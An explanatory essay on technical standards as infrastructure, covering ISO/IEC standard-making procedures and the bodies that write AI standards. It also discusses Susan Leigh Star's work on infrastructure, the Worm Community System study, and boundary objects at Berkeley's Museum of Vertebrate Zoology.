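# Standards as infrastructure: how shared technical standards let different groups and systems work together

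## What technical standards are and how they are made

A technical standard is an agreed, documented rule for how to make, measure, describe or connect something, which many parties are meant to use repeatedly. There are standards for the width of railway track, the names of diseases and the format of a web page. From the late 1980s the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and her colleagues argued that such rules are a kind of infrastructure. In their view, people rely on standards without noticing them, standards need continual maintenance, and they serve some users better than others. This argument is also relevant to the standards that committees are now writing for artificial intelligence (AI).

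In *How things (actor-net)work*, Bowker and Star (2002) give the example of a radio that is built in Japan, plugged into a wall in Champaign, Illinois, and used to hear world news from the BBC. This depends on many agreements. The plug's pins must fit the socket, and the set must accept the American grid's voltage and 60-hertz alternating current. The transmitter and receiver must use the same band of the radio spectrum and the same method of encoding sound on a wave. Inside the case, screws must fit their threads and each component must match the electrical value printed on it. Following David Turnbull, Bowker and Star note that builders could put up Chartres cathedral without standard blueprints or standard sizes of stone. Nobody could build a modern housing estate that way, because wiring, gas, sewers, timber and screws from many suppliers have to fit together in the same house.

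### Standards, laws, classifications and customs

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard narrowly, as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" and that has both consensus and the approval of a recognised body. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, uses the same definition. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli define a standard more broadly, as any rule by which an expert body prescribes the quality or performance of a product or practice, formally or in effect. Their definition includes the output of business consortia and open-source communities.

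Unlike laws, standards are voluntary and spread mainly through market forces, as Mueller and Yoo (2025) explain in *Taking Standards Seriously*. However, legislators can write a standard into a statute, and the European Union gives a legal advantage to products that follow certain "harmonised" standards. Bowker and Star put more weight on enforcement than Mueller and Yoo do. They remark that anyone can declare Esperanto the language of diplomacy, but the choice will probably fail without some body to enforce it.

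Lawyers also use the word "standard" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean an open-ended test such as "do not drive unreasonably fast". They contrast this with a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 60 miles per hour. Mueller and Yoo point out that technical standards resemble the speed limit.

A classification sorts things, whereas a standard specifies how to do something. Bowker and Star describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. They add that "every successful standard imposes a classification system". For example, an electrician cannot apply a wiring rule without categories of cable, room and load. The same document can be both a classification and a standard. Bowker and Star treat the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's list of diagnoses, as a classification. In a review of the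 sociological research, *A World of Standards but not a Standard World*, Timmermans and Epstein (2010) list it among standards because it keeps the meaning of a diagnosis stable across hospitals and decades.

Customs also coordinate strangers, but nobody drafts them. Timmermans and Epstein concede that there is no clear line between customs and standards. A building code is explicit, while the "high standards" of a profession rest on shared understanding, and the two often reinforce each other. Timmermans and Epstein also draw on the organisation scholars Nils Brunsson and Bengt Jacobsson to contrast standards with commands, since a standard can coordinate people where a state or organisation is too weak to give orders. That helps to explain why standards matter so much between countries, where no one can give orders to everyone.

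### What a standard can fix

Interface standards specify how two things connect. USB-C specifies a cable and a connector, and a rail gauge specifies the distance between rails. An ordinary train can't run from one gauge of track onto another. Standards for measurement and terminology define what numbers and words mean, so that results from different places can be compared. ISO/IEC 22989, for instance, defines the basic concepts of AI. Performance standards set a result that a product must achieve, and often the test for it. The engineers' association IEEE has one on the security of operating systems in connected vehicles.

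Management standards set requirements for how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how a company manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it manages its work with AI. A company could therefore follow such a standard and still sell a poor product.

Timmermans and Epstein classify standards differently. They separate design standards from procedural standards, which prescribe the steps to take under given conditions, and from performance standards, such as the highest acceptable rate of complications for an operation. For AI, companies' incentives to adopt a standard matter more than how it is classified. Companies adopt interface standards with little prompting because compatible products reach more customers. According to Roberts and Ziosi, companies usually need pressure from regulators or buyers, or concern for their reputation, to adopt standards that protect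 other people from harm. Much of the work on AI standards has focused on these protective standards.

A single firm's design can become a *de facto* standard without going through a committee, once enough people use it. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for computing on its graphics processors, which was for a time almost indispensable for training advanced AI models. Committee approval also does not guarantee adoption. Wi-Fi, which is based on the IEEE 802.11 standard, became the main way to connect devices to a local network because it had better range and speed than Bluetooth, which many people had once expected to fill that role.

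Mueller and Yoo see such contests as decided by merit. Bowker and Star are more doubtful. They write that no natural law makes the technically superior standard win, and they mention the usual examples of the QWERTY keyboard, the VHS video format and the operating system DOS. Both views can hold if timing matters. People choosing their first wireless network could compare range and speed, but a typist offered a better keyboard has already learned the old one.

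### From proposal to revision

Committees follow written procedures. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds the same six broad stages at ISO, IEEE and other bodies, though the details differ. The ISO and IEC rules are the most relevant for AI. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) combines the two organizations' procedures into a single text for the first time, and it took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

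ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. For each committee, a national body can be a participating member, which must vote, or an observer, or it can stay out. A new standard begins as a proposal from a national body, another committee or an outside organisation with formal liaison status. The proposer must justify the work and name a project leader. Participating members then normally have twelve weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must also commit experts to the project.

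A working group of experts writes the draft. National bodies appoint most of these experts, who act as individuals rather than as representatives of their country. Once the group agrees on a text, all members of the committee have eight to sixteen weeks to comment on it. The committee must respond to every comment. Further drafts circulate until the chair finds that the participating members have reached consensus, or until the committee abandons or defers the project.

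The text then goes to all national bodies, including those that took no part in the committee, for a twelve-week vote. ISO expects each body to show the text to as wide a range of people in its country as possible and to base its vote on their comments. The text is approved if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO does not count abstentions or negative votes without technical comments.

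The second condition is often harder to meet. If 30 participating members vote, 20 for and 10 against, they meet the two-thirds requirement exactly. But a third of the votes are negative, so the draft fails unless at least ten other countries vote in favour.

If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO or IEC can publish it directly. Otherwise the committee revises it, and a final draft usually goes to a six-week vote with the same thresholds. The project has 36 months to reach this approval stage, with one possible extension of up to twelve months, and lapses automatically if it misses the deadline. The Japanese Standards Association recorded a recent ISO development time of 29.8 months, 2.7 months shorter than in 2023.

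The committee remains responsible for a standard after publication. Each standard has a "stability date", until which users can expect it to stay the same. For a first edition, this is at most five years after publication. Before that date, the committee must decide whether to confirm the standard, change it or withdraw it. A confirmation can last up to twelve years and can be repeated without limit, so a standard can stay in force for decades if the committee keeps finding it valid. From May 2027, stability dates replace ISO's system of periodic review.

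### Consensus, participation and money

In these rules, "consensus" means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", after a process that tries to take all views into account. It need not be unanimous. The chair, in consultation with the committee's manager, judges whether consensus exists, and the leadership also decides case by case which interests count as concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve their objection but may go ahead if that fails. If there is doubt about consensus, a two-thirds vote can be enough.

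An objection counts as sustained opposition only if someone voices it at a minuted meeting and maintains it. This favours people who can attend meetings for years. ISO has more than 250 active technical committees, and over three-quarters of its members come from developing countries. Consumers are represented through Consumers International and national committees. Outside organisations with liaison status can comment and, in some categories, send experts, but cannot vote.

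ISO estimates that its secretariat in Geneva accounts for only about one-fifth of the cost of its standards work. The organisations that manage projects and lend experts bear the rest, in working time and travel. The *Guide for U.S. Delegates to ISO and IEC Meetings*, from the US national standards body, ANSI, states that a delegate's employer "has agreed to financially support" their participation.

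According to *Shaping the future through standards*, ISO's income in 2024 was 49.9 million Swiss francs, including 22.6 million from membership fees and about 22 million from standards sold directly or through national members. ISO spent 44.6 million on operations. If the one-fifth estimate holds for that year, other organisations contributed work worth nearly 180 million francs outside ISO's accounts.

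For AI, five bodies matter most:

- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of a joint committee of ISO and IEC, which has issued dozens of international AI standards, most of them on management, concepts and terminology.
- IEEE, through its Standards Association, writes standards on matters such as testing the robustness of AI systems and handling ethical concerns during design.
- NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a federal agency that publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and develops methods of testing and evaluation.
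- CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations that work together, are writing the standards that support the EU's AI Act, through a joint committee called JTC 21.
- ETSI, a European body with its roots in telecommunications, works on the security of AI systems.

### The question Star and her colleagues asked

Star came from the sociology of work, an American tradition whose researchers watched what people did all day in hospitals, laboratories and workshops instead of relying on job descriptions. Anselm Strauss, one of its leading figures, was her teacher and later her co-author. Among other things, he had studied the work patients and staff have to do when one treatment for an illness causes problems that need another. Star brought the same attention to labour to her studies of science and computing.

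She did this with different collaborators. With James Griesemer, a philosopher of biology, she studied how amateurs and professionals worked together to build up a natural history museum. With Karen Ruhleder, an information systems researcher, she studied geneticists who were getting a shared computer system. She worked on classifications and standards with Geoffrey Bowker, a historian of science and technology, and edited a book on standards with the sociologist Martha Lampland. Timmermans and Epstein recall that Lampland and Star called standards "boring things". People stop looking at them, which is one reason they are so hard to change.

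Bowker and Star compare technology that simply works to a good waiter, who clears a table as if by magic. They write that there is "a lot of hard labor in effortless ease", and they ask of the radio, "Who does that work?" The wall socket alone required engineers to argue over the shape of the plug, employers to pay for their travel, inspectors to test the wiring and an electrician to install it. Bowker and Star argue that much of this labour is badly paid and that theories of technology mostly leave it out. Their remedy is what Bowker calls "infrastructural inversion", which means bringing dull background processes to the foreground and treating them as a place where people settle questions of politics and knowledge. What counts as background varies from person to person, since the socket that a listener never thinks about is an electrician's work. For this reason, Star came to define infrastructure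 as a relation between a system and the people who use it.

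## Infrastructure as a relation between a system and its users

In a 1994 conference paper, Star and Ruhleder called infrastructure "fundamentally and always a relation, never a thing" (Star and Ruhleder, 1994). In a later paper with almost the same title, *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) argue that how people deal with infrastructure is missing from the usual picture of it, as something engineers build and other things then run on unnoticed, as trains run on rails. A cook relies on the household water supply to make dinner without thinking about it, while a plumber works on the same pipes and a city planner treats them as a variable in a complex equation. Star and Ruhleder conclude that it is more useful to ask when something is infrastructure than what infrastructure is.

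They took the question from Yrjö Engeström's essay "When Is a Tool?", which holds that an object becomes a tool in practice, for someone engaged in a particular activity. In New Alphabet School's *Scaffolding Hard and Soft Critical and Generative Infrastructures*, Shannon Mattern quotes Star and Bowker's example of a railway engineer, for whom the rails are infrastructure only when she is a passenger.

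Every group wants tools that suit its own way of working, but a system that spans many places needs common standards. Star and Ruhleder write that infrastructure "occurs when the tension between local and global is resolved", so that people in one place can use a large-scale technology as naturally as they use their own tools. They add that infrastructure occurs only for particular people, since no system suits everyone.

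### The nine dimensions

Star and Ruhleder list eight dimensions of infrastructure, and the cook's tap illustrates several of them. The first, *embeddedness*, means that infrastructure sits inside other structures, social arrangements and technologies. Water pipes run through walls and under streets, and the supply depends on a utility that reads meters and sends bills. *Transparency* means that people do not have to reinvent or assemble the system for each task, so the cook just turns the tap. Star (2002), in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, recalls how long it took her, as a sociologist among computer scientists, to learn what they meant by "transparent", and jokes that the word really means opaque. *Reach or scope* means that infrastructure extends beyond a single event or site. A bucket chain at a fire lacks this reach because it delivers water to one place for only an hour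 or so.

People *learn infrastructure as part of membership* in a community of practice, a group that shares a kind of work and the habits, tools and terms that go with it. Members take the infrastructure for granted, while outsiders have to study it. A geneticist can read a genetic map, but a visitor to the laboratory needs someone to explain it. Infrastructure also has *links with conventions of practice*, and each shapes the other. The daily cycle of work affects electricity demand and prices, which in turn affect when people work. Computer makers kept the QWERTY keyboard that generations of typists had learned, and its limitations then shaped the design of computer furniture.

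New infrastructure *builds on an installed base*, meaning the equipment, software, skills and habits already in use. Optical fibres, for instance, run along old railway lines. Infrastructure also *becomes visible upon breakdown*, as when a server fails, a bridge washes out or the power goes off. Backup equipment has a similar effect, as when a hospital's standby generator reminds staff that the mains can fail.

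*The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (Star, 1999) added a ninth dimension, which is that people fix infrastructure in modular increments, "not all at once or globally" (quoted in Nova, *Infrastructures as indicators*, 2007). Infrastructure is large and layered and means different things in different places, so changing it takes time and negotiation. A city replacing its lead water pipes works street by street, and each new length has to fit the old pipes at both ends.

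### Standards as part of the definition

The remaining dimension is *embodiment of standards*. According to Star and Ruhleder, a system becomes transparent by plugging into other systems and tools in a standardised way. The listener who plugs in Bowker and Star's Japanese radio can ignore the electrical rules because the manufacturer has already followed them. Without common rules, people would have to take measurements and perhaps call an electrician for each new appliance, and nobody could take electricity for granted. On this account, standards are part of what makes a system infrastructure, because they let people stop noticing it.

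A simple act can depend on many standards. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) write that anyone sending an email relies on more than two hundred formally adopted Internet standards, a "cascade" that has to work together. In the dial-up era, some of these standards linked the computer to the telephone network and some encoded binary data as sound. Others governed how messages passed between networks and how documents were attached to them, though the sender only had to press a button. Users notice such standards when they don't match, as when a traveller arrives in a foreign country without an adaptor for the local sockets.

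Star and Ruhleder qualify their description of this dimension by noting that conflicting conventions often modify infrastructure. They remark that "one person's standard is in fact another's chaos". A university might standardise on one kind of computer so that its support staff can look after every machine. This makes computing easier for most departments but harder for a laboratory that needs a different kind. Star and Ruhleder came across this problem in the study from which they developed their definition.

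### The Worm Community System

The study concerned software for biologists who work on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a microscopic, transparent worm. Researchers can freeze the worms, post them to another laboratory and thaw them out alive, so specimens and information about them constantly move between laboratories. In 1994 the field had about 1,400 scientists in some 120 laboratories around the world. The community was friendly, and until recently most members had been taught by the field's founders or by the founders' students. Then the Human Genome Initiative chose the worm as a model organism, and newcomers arrived from other fields. Senior biologists hoped that a shared computer system would help the community stay close as it grew.

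The Worm Community System was a digital library with links between its parts. It contained diagrams of the worm's anatomy, a regularly updated genetic map, a directory of scientists, a thesaurus, a separately developed database called acedb and the field's newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. Researchers could add their own annotations. The main designers were computer scientists, some with a background in biology. They worked closely with several worm biologists and incorporated their requests.

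Star and Ruhleder joined the project as ethnographers, interviewing and observing more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories in the United States and Canada. The work took about three years, though they give its dates once as 1991–1994 and once as 1991–1995. They also evaluated the project, passing on bug reports and warning the designers when a feature would violate the community's norms.

Most of the biologists said they liked the system. They found it easy to use at conference demonstrations, and one recalled, "I just turned it on, pushed buttons". Yet most never signed on. The full version ran on a Sun workstation, a powerful Unix computer. People could also reach it over a network from a Macintosh or, with fewer functions, from a PC. Before anyone could use the system, someone in the laboratory had to buy a suitable computer, choose and configure windowing software, learn to transfer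 files over the Internet and find the right address in an issue of the *Gazette*. Most biologists, unlike the designers, had no friends or colleagues they could ask about such things.

The number of users was hard to establish. In one large city with several laboratories listed as user sites, one of the two ethnographers spent almost a week looking for someone who used the system. Each person she asked knew of someone in another laboratory who supposedly did, and she concluded that nobody was using it. They all meant to start "any day now". Star and Ruhleder do not think these people were lying. From a distance, the remaining steps looked so trivial that people discounted them. Star later said more bluntly that some people had claimed to use the system when they did not, and that some used it in front of the evaluators and then went back to their familiar tools. A survey of users would probably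 have overstated how far the system had spread.

### Three orders of issues

Star and Ruhleder used the communication theorist Gregory Bateson's distinction between levels of message to explain why help with installation would not have been enough. "The cat is on the mat" is a statement of fact. "I was lying when I said the cat was on the mat" is about how far to trust the earlier statement, and gives no information about where the cat is. At a third level, people can disagree about how to judge whether someone was lying. The context changes at each level, so a better answer at one level does not settle a question at the next.

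Star and Ruhleder apply the same idea to the problems of getting a system into use. First-order issues are those that more money, time, training or information can solve. One laboratory could use the system only in the evenings and at weekends, because the computer belonged to plant researchers on the floor above. Another, in a cramped high-rise, had no room for an extra machine. A student said a colleague had needed three months to get something to print under Unix.

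Second-order issues arise when solutions interact with each other or with their surroundings in unforeseen ways. A laboratory could buy a Sun workstation to solve its equipment problem, then find that the campus computer centre would not support it. One student who asked such a centre for help was told to find a Unix expert and buy him pizza. Money alone did not determine whether a laboratory could use the system. One of the richest laboratories had a large grant to connect all of biology on its campus, but could not run the system because it was still waiting for network cables and workstations. One of the poorest, with outdated IBM PCs, used it actively because its head enjoyed tinkering with computers.

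The *Gazette* caused another problem of this kind. The designers thought that updating the newsletter continually, instead of publishing it at intervals, was an obvious improvement. Some biologists agreed, but others objected that deadlines made them write and gave them a fixed time to read. In one laboratory, the members divided up each printed issue and used it to learn about other people's work. Continual updating would have ended a routine that people depended on.

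Third-order issues are political or involve disputes that may never end, and more workstations would not have resolved them. A directory of who was working on what would have helped people cooperate, but rivals could also have used it to learn which gene to rush to study. Some biologists wanted to keep their annotations private for a while, which angered one laboratory head because the system was supposed to serve the whole community. People also doubted whether an annotation counted as a publication, and whether building shared tools would help anyone's career. One researcher said "you don't get a Ph.D." for such work.

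Many of the failures came from people treating a problem as lower-order than it was. A designer might tell a biologist to install the windowing software and transfer the file. Someone who knew Unix could simply follow this instruction, but the biologist had to work out what these things were and whether they were worth learning in a department full of Macs. Star and Ruhleder call this a "double bind", Bateson's term for the position of someone who receives conflicting messages at different levels. Their argument depends only on the observation that designers and users could discuss the same instruction without seeing that they had different problems, and not on the theory of schizophrenia for which Bateson developed the term.

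The system became working infrastructure for a few laboratories, but not for the field. Most biologists turned to Gopher and Mosaic, early programs for finding information on the Internet, and then to the World Wide Web. These had fewer functions but ran on many kinds of machines, and campus support staff knew about them. By September 1995 the latest version of the Worm Community System was based entirely on Web technology. Star and Ruhleder judged that the original would probably never become infrastructure.

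Hesmondhalgh (2022), in *The Infrastructural Turn in Media and Internet Research*, finds this unsurprising, since it amounts to scientists preferring the Web to an early system on a closed network. This explanation has some merit, because the Web arrived during the study and nobody can tell how many biologists would have signed on without it. However, the designers had consulted users, tested prototypes and acted on the comments, as software textbooks recommend. Their users were pleased with the system, but most still did not use it. The study is therefore good evidence that liking a system is a poor predictor of coming to rely on it, but weaker evidence for any single cause of the failure.

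### Infrastructural inversion

If people overlook the things they rely on, they will say little about infrastructure when a researcher asks them what matters. Star and her colleagues therefore used Bowker's method of infrastructural inversion, which Star and Ruhleder sum up as "Substrate becomes substance". The researcher picks something dull that an activity depends on, then asks who made it, what choices they built into it and how the activity would change if it were different.

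The method also changes what counts as an explanation. Star and Ruhleder cite the historian JoAnne Yates, who showed that the file folder was central to changes in how managers controlled American firms, which a conventional history might credit to far-sighted executives. The sociologist Howard Becker treated art in a similar way. Concerts usually last about three hours, and theatre rentals and the schedules of ticket takers and parking attendants depend on that length. Composers occasionally write eight-hour pieces, but performances are rare because so many people would have to rearrange their work.

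Star tried the method on a packet of poppy seeds. A tiny map on the back divided the United States into a few broad planting zones, leaving out Alaska and Hawaii, and showed that she should plant between September and February. A map for gardeners in the American West accounted for the coastal fog around San Diego and gave her a season from May to February. The maps differed because the people who drew them had different readers in mind and chose different levels of detail, so neither was simply wrong. Most buyers would never notice that anyone had made these choices.

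Inversion can mislead researchers if they use it to expose villains. Star warned against responding to a classification with "ah ha, a bias!", which she considered bad fieldwork and, after the first thrill, boring. She wanted researchers to find out what the choice of classification changed in people's work. Inversion also does not show that the background caused an outcome. Yates's file folders and Becker's concert times are persuasive examples because we can trace the steps from each to what people did.

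### The staircase test

In a teaching summary of Star's work, Thompson (2026) illustrates the relational definition with a staircase. Someone who walks up to a first-floor office barely notices the stairs, but they are a barrier to a wheelchair user. Star makes the same point about the Web, where "one person's infrastructure is another's brick wall" because graphics and graphics standards help sighted people and obstruct blind people.

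The definition fits this case well. The stairs are the same object for both people, so no description of the concrete could explain the difference. The example also narrows one of the nine dimensions, because it shows that infrastructure "becomes visible upon breakdown" only to the people it serves. The walker notices the stairs when a step crumbles, but the wheelchair user notices them every day, even when they are working as the architect intended.

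A single staircase, however, has little reach, so it fits the list poorly unless one includes the building rules that fix the size of steps everywhere. Star and Ruhleder say that infrastructure has no absolute boundary, and they do not specify how many of the dimensions something must have. A second difficulty is that the stairs are not infrastructure for either the wheelchair user, whom they shut out, or the builder, who is repairing them. Anyone who uses the definition to study who benefits from a system has to say which of these relations they mean.

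### Whether anything can count as infrastructure

The definition has spread well beyond the study of scientists' computers. Pipek and Wulf (2009) used Star and Ruhleder's list as a basis for designing information technology in organisations. In media research, Hesmondhalgh credits Star and her colleagues with countering inflated talk about the Internet by drawing attention to its ordinary workings. But he complains that researchers now apply the word "infrastructure" to algorithms, websites and social structure in general, and that one group of conference organisers applied it to Wikipedia. He doubts that the word is still useful for analysis if it can mean all of these.

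Drawing on a critique by Lee and Schmidt in *A bridge too far?* (2018), Hesmondhalgh traces this looseness to Star and Ruhleder. If infrastructure is infrastructure only while people use it, then by the same logic a chair is a chair only while someone sits on it. If it is infrastructure only for certain users, the example of the water supply seems arbitrary, since the cook, the plumber and the planner presumably all understand that they are dealing with one system that delivers water. In this view, Star and Ruhleder's definition is relativist because it makes the facts depend on who is looking. Hesmondhalgh adds that the dimensions are banal and vague, and that several would still be true with "organisation" or "culture" in place of "infrastructure".

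The comparison with the chair is easier to answer. Star and Ruhleder write that something becomes infrastructure "in relation to organized practices", and a practice such as cooking does not end when the cook turns off the tap, so the water supply is still infrastructure for the household overnight. The point about the plumber is stronger. Plumbers know that they are repairing infrastructure in the ordinary sense, and Star and Ruhleder cause confusion by using the same word for something narrower, reliance without attention. They accept the ordinary sense for everyday conversation, but they worry that designers and policymakers who talk about infrastructure as a thing will overlook how differently groups are placed and end up standardising on what suits the most powerful one.

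The charge of relativism is weaker, because whether a laboratory relies on a system is a matter of fact that an observer can get wrong. Star and Ruhleder's definition can also rule a system out. By that definition, the Worm Community System was not infrastructure for most of the biologists, even though its builders intended it as infrastructure and had a list of user sites.

It is harder to decide where an infrastructure begins and ends. Larkin (2013), in *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure*, asks what the infrastructure of his computer is. Electricity is the obvious answer, but computers also regulate the electricity supply, so each is infrastructure for the other. The answer could also include oil production, financial markets, software protocols and the user's education. Larkin concludes that infrastructures are not simply "out there", since naming one means selecting some parts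 of a network and leaving out others. A careful researcher makes the reasons for that selection clear. This is a better defence of the term than the one Hesmondhalgh attributes to the communication scholar Christian Sandvig, who accepts that the term is inchoate but values the research it has inspired. Even if that research is good, a vague term can make it hard to tell whether two researchers are studying the same thing.

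Larkin objects to the idea that infrastructure is invisible, which he calls "flatly untenable" as a general description. In Mumbai, residents of one slum named their water pipes after the politicians who had supplied them. When Indonesia launched its first satellite, President Suharto pressed a button set among the jewels of a ceremonial dagger. *Internet-human infrastructures* (2020) describes the volunteers' computer network in Havana, whose cables are strung between houses in full view of the street.

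Some of this criticism misreads Star. Larkin quotes her as saying that infrastructure is "by definition invisible", but in her 2002 article Star presents this as the common-sense idea she started with, and then calls it "too shallow and too absolute". Transparency in her sense also concerns attention during use, so a cable in plain sight can be transparent to someone who sends a message through it without thinking about it. Larkin's report of villagers in Zanzibar is a stronger objection. They knew how much electricity each of their appliances consumed, so they were aware of the supply even when it worked. People who pay heavily for a service, or who cannot count on it, may never stop noticing it. The definition does not distinguish reliance from inattention, although the two often occur together.

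Researchers still use the definition alongside these criticisms. The reading list for the CSCW 2026 Infrastructure Workshop, at a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, includes Star and Ruhleder's article, Lee and Schmidt's critique, and a systematic review of infrastructure studies in human–computer interaction that Lyu, Cai and Carroll published in October 2025. The criticisms mean that claims about technical standards need to be more precise. Saying that a plug standard is infrastructure for people boiling water at home, but not for the electrician or the visitor with a foreign plug, is more informative than just calling it "infrastructure", and someone could check whether it is true.

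## How groups cooperate without agreeing: boundary objects and standard forms

The designers and biologists around the Worm Community System often misread each other, and most laboratories never came to rely on the system. Star had already studied a case in which people with different aims built something together. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Scientists, hobbyists, fur trappers and university officials all contributed to the museum's collection, though they had different ideas of what it was for. Star and Griesemer attribute the museum's success partly to strict methods for collecting and recording animals, and partly to what they call "boundary objects", things that several groups use together while each understands them in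 its own way.

### What each group wanted

Annie Montague Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908. She paid for the building, the salaries and the expeditions, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. She was a keen amateur naturalist who went on many collecting trips with her partner, Louise Kellogg. She wanted to record the animals of California before farms and towns displaced them, and she cared much more about the quality of the specimens than about evolutionary theory.

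Her first director, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell, wanted to extend Darwin's theory, which said little about the environmental forces behind natural selection. Grinnell believed that changes in the environment drove natural selection. To study this, he had to know which species and subspecies lived together in a place, at what time of day and year, and how the mixture changed over decades. Even a handsome specimen was almost useless for this work if its origin was unknown. Grinnell also hoped to make Berkeley a "center of authority" on the West Coast, when western biologists were struggling for recognition in the east.

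Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and wanted to protect Californian wildlife, and working with scientists gave their conservation efforts more standing. Many of the trappers cared about neither science nor conservation. They supplied animals in return for money, information about hunting, or an edible animal that the collectors did not need. University administrators wanted national prestige and local goodwill, and would house a museum as long as Alexander paid for it. Alexander was upset when the university's president praised her work in terms of what it cost, but Grinnell told her that this was natural, since money was "the common standard".

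The sociologists Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law had already described how scientists gain the help of outsiders. In their model, a scientist persuades other people that his or her project will get them what they want, and so becomes a gatekeeper they all have to go through. Star and Griesemer thought this model took only the scientist's point of view. At Berkeley, Alexander was drawing Grinnell into her conservation project while he was drawing her into his research, and the university was using both to raise its standing. None of them could redefine the others' interests at will without risking losing their help.

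### Agreeing on how, but not on why

Grinnell described his recording system to Alexander in a letter of November 1907, before the museum existed. He admitted that it seemed complex but promised "detailed, exact and easily get-at-able records". A handout for his students told collectors to number everything from an expedition in a single series, including nests, eggs and animals killed on the road. They had to record the altitude and county of each find, and to pack even faeces and the contents of cheek pouches with a label. It also told them to "attend minutely to proper punctuation" and to write full notes, because nobody could foresee what later researchers would need.

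A collector could follow these instructions without knowing any ecology, which Star and Griesemer consider the instructions' main strength. Amateurs and professionals might have disagreed about evolution, but they could all discuss how to preserve a skin or fill in a notebook. The instructions had to be strict enough to produce comparable records and simple enough to follow in a camp. Collectors had other problems too. Kellogg's notebook for 20 March 1911 records that two animals, probably a civet and a raccoon, had taken the bait from two of her traps, and that 21 traps in the grass had caught only two voles.

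Several other American museums adopted Grinnell's rules, and Berkeley was still teaching them when Star and Griesemer wrote about them, although later museum workers found them quaint and fussy.

### Four types of boundary object

Star and Griesemer define boundary objects as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Such an object is loosely structured in common use and becomes more tightly structured when one group uses it for its own work. It can be physical, such as a specimen, or abstract, such as the idea of a species. The museum's boundary objects emerged as people worked together, without anyone planning them as a set. Star and Griesemer describe four types and say there are probably more.

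A *repository* is an ordered collection with a standard index, such as a library. The museum was one, and people could take out what they needed without first agreeing on what the collection was for. One zoologist could compare the skulls of a single species while another looked at every animal from one valley.

An *ideal type* is a simplified description, such as a diagram or an atlas, that does not match any one case exactly. The museum's example is the species. No individual bird exactly matches the description of a "song sparrow", but a bird-watcher and a theorist could both use the name and add the detail they needed.

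Objects with *coincident boundaries* have the same outline but different contents. Amateur collectors and conservationists made maps of California that showed campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same state border but were shaded to show ecological "life zones". For Grinnell, the border enclosed a natural laboratory. It also suited the administrators, who had a duty to serve the people of the state, and the amateurs, who wanted to save its wildlife.

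*Standardised forms* are the type of boundary object closest to technical standards. Collectors who worked far apart filled in the same form when they obtained an animal, so the museum received the same kinds of information from all of them. Latour calls such things "immutable mobiles" because they can travel far without the information they carry changing.

### The route of one specimen

Star and Griesemer's evidence is detailed enough to reconstruct an animal's typical route through the museum, though they do not trace a single animal themselves. A trapper who caught a bobcat would value it for the price of its skin. Alexander would also want an intact skull, and in 1911 she complained that trappers could hardly be persuaded to stop hitting animals on the head. She would pay for the extra care, and the trapper would never have to learn why the skull mattered.

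The collector gives the bobcat a number and records the date, altitude, county and habitat on the form. An amateur sees the animal as a reminder of the expedition and a record of wildlife under threat. At the museum, beetles eat the remaining flesh off the bones, and a member of staff copies the details from the form onto a label and into the catalogue. Grinnell insisted on trained people for this job because mistakes on labels ended up in published research. He also thought that any record filed out of order was effectively lost.

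Grinnell now needs the record more than the bobcat. He adds the species to a list of the animals found in that area and uses such lists to draw a map of ecological zones. He then lays maps of temperature, rainfall or humidity over it and looks for the factor whose limits best match those of the animals' ranges. The administrators probably never see the bobcat or the form. They judge the museum by the money and prestige it brings the university.

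A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is "just dead meat". If the collector leaves out the location, the trapper has still been paid and the amateur still has a bobcat, but Grinnell can't put the specimen on his map.

### Whether cooperation needs consensus

Star and Griesemer conclude that consensus is "not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

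1. The groups that have to work together differ in their aims and in how they understand the work.
2. Getting them to agree on these things would be costly or impossible.
3. A shared object can be loose in common use and precise in each group's own use.
4. Groups can therefore cooperate through such an object without agreeing on aims or meanings.

The museum's letters show that the groups differed, but only up to a point. Star and Griesemer report that many participants shared the goal of preserving California's nature, and that those who did not took part for money. All of them came to agree on keeping samples as intact and well labelled as possible. The museum therefore depended on agreement about procedure and some agreement about purpose. Its members cooperated without consensus only in the narrower sense that they did not need to agree on what the specimens meant or why the procedure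 mattered.

There is less evidence about how hard consensus is to reach. Star and Griesemer do not describe anyone trying to convert the trappers to ecology, so their study cannot show how hard that would have been. Star drew on wider experience in a later article about the concept, published in French as *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010) and later in German in a collection of her work, *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (Star, 2017). She recalled that in her studies of scientists, consensus was rare and fragile, while cooperation went on without much trouble. The difficulty of reaching consensus helps to explain why people put up with vague shared objects. The conclusion that groups can cooperate without consensus does not strictly depend on that difficulty, because one clear case is enough to show that it can happen. Standards committees do reach consensus in ISO's sense, but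 on a text that members can accept for different reasons.

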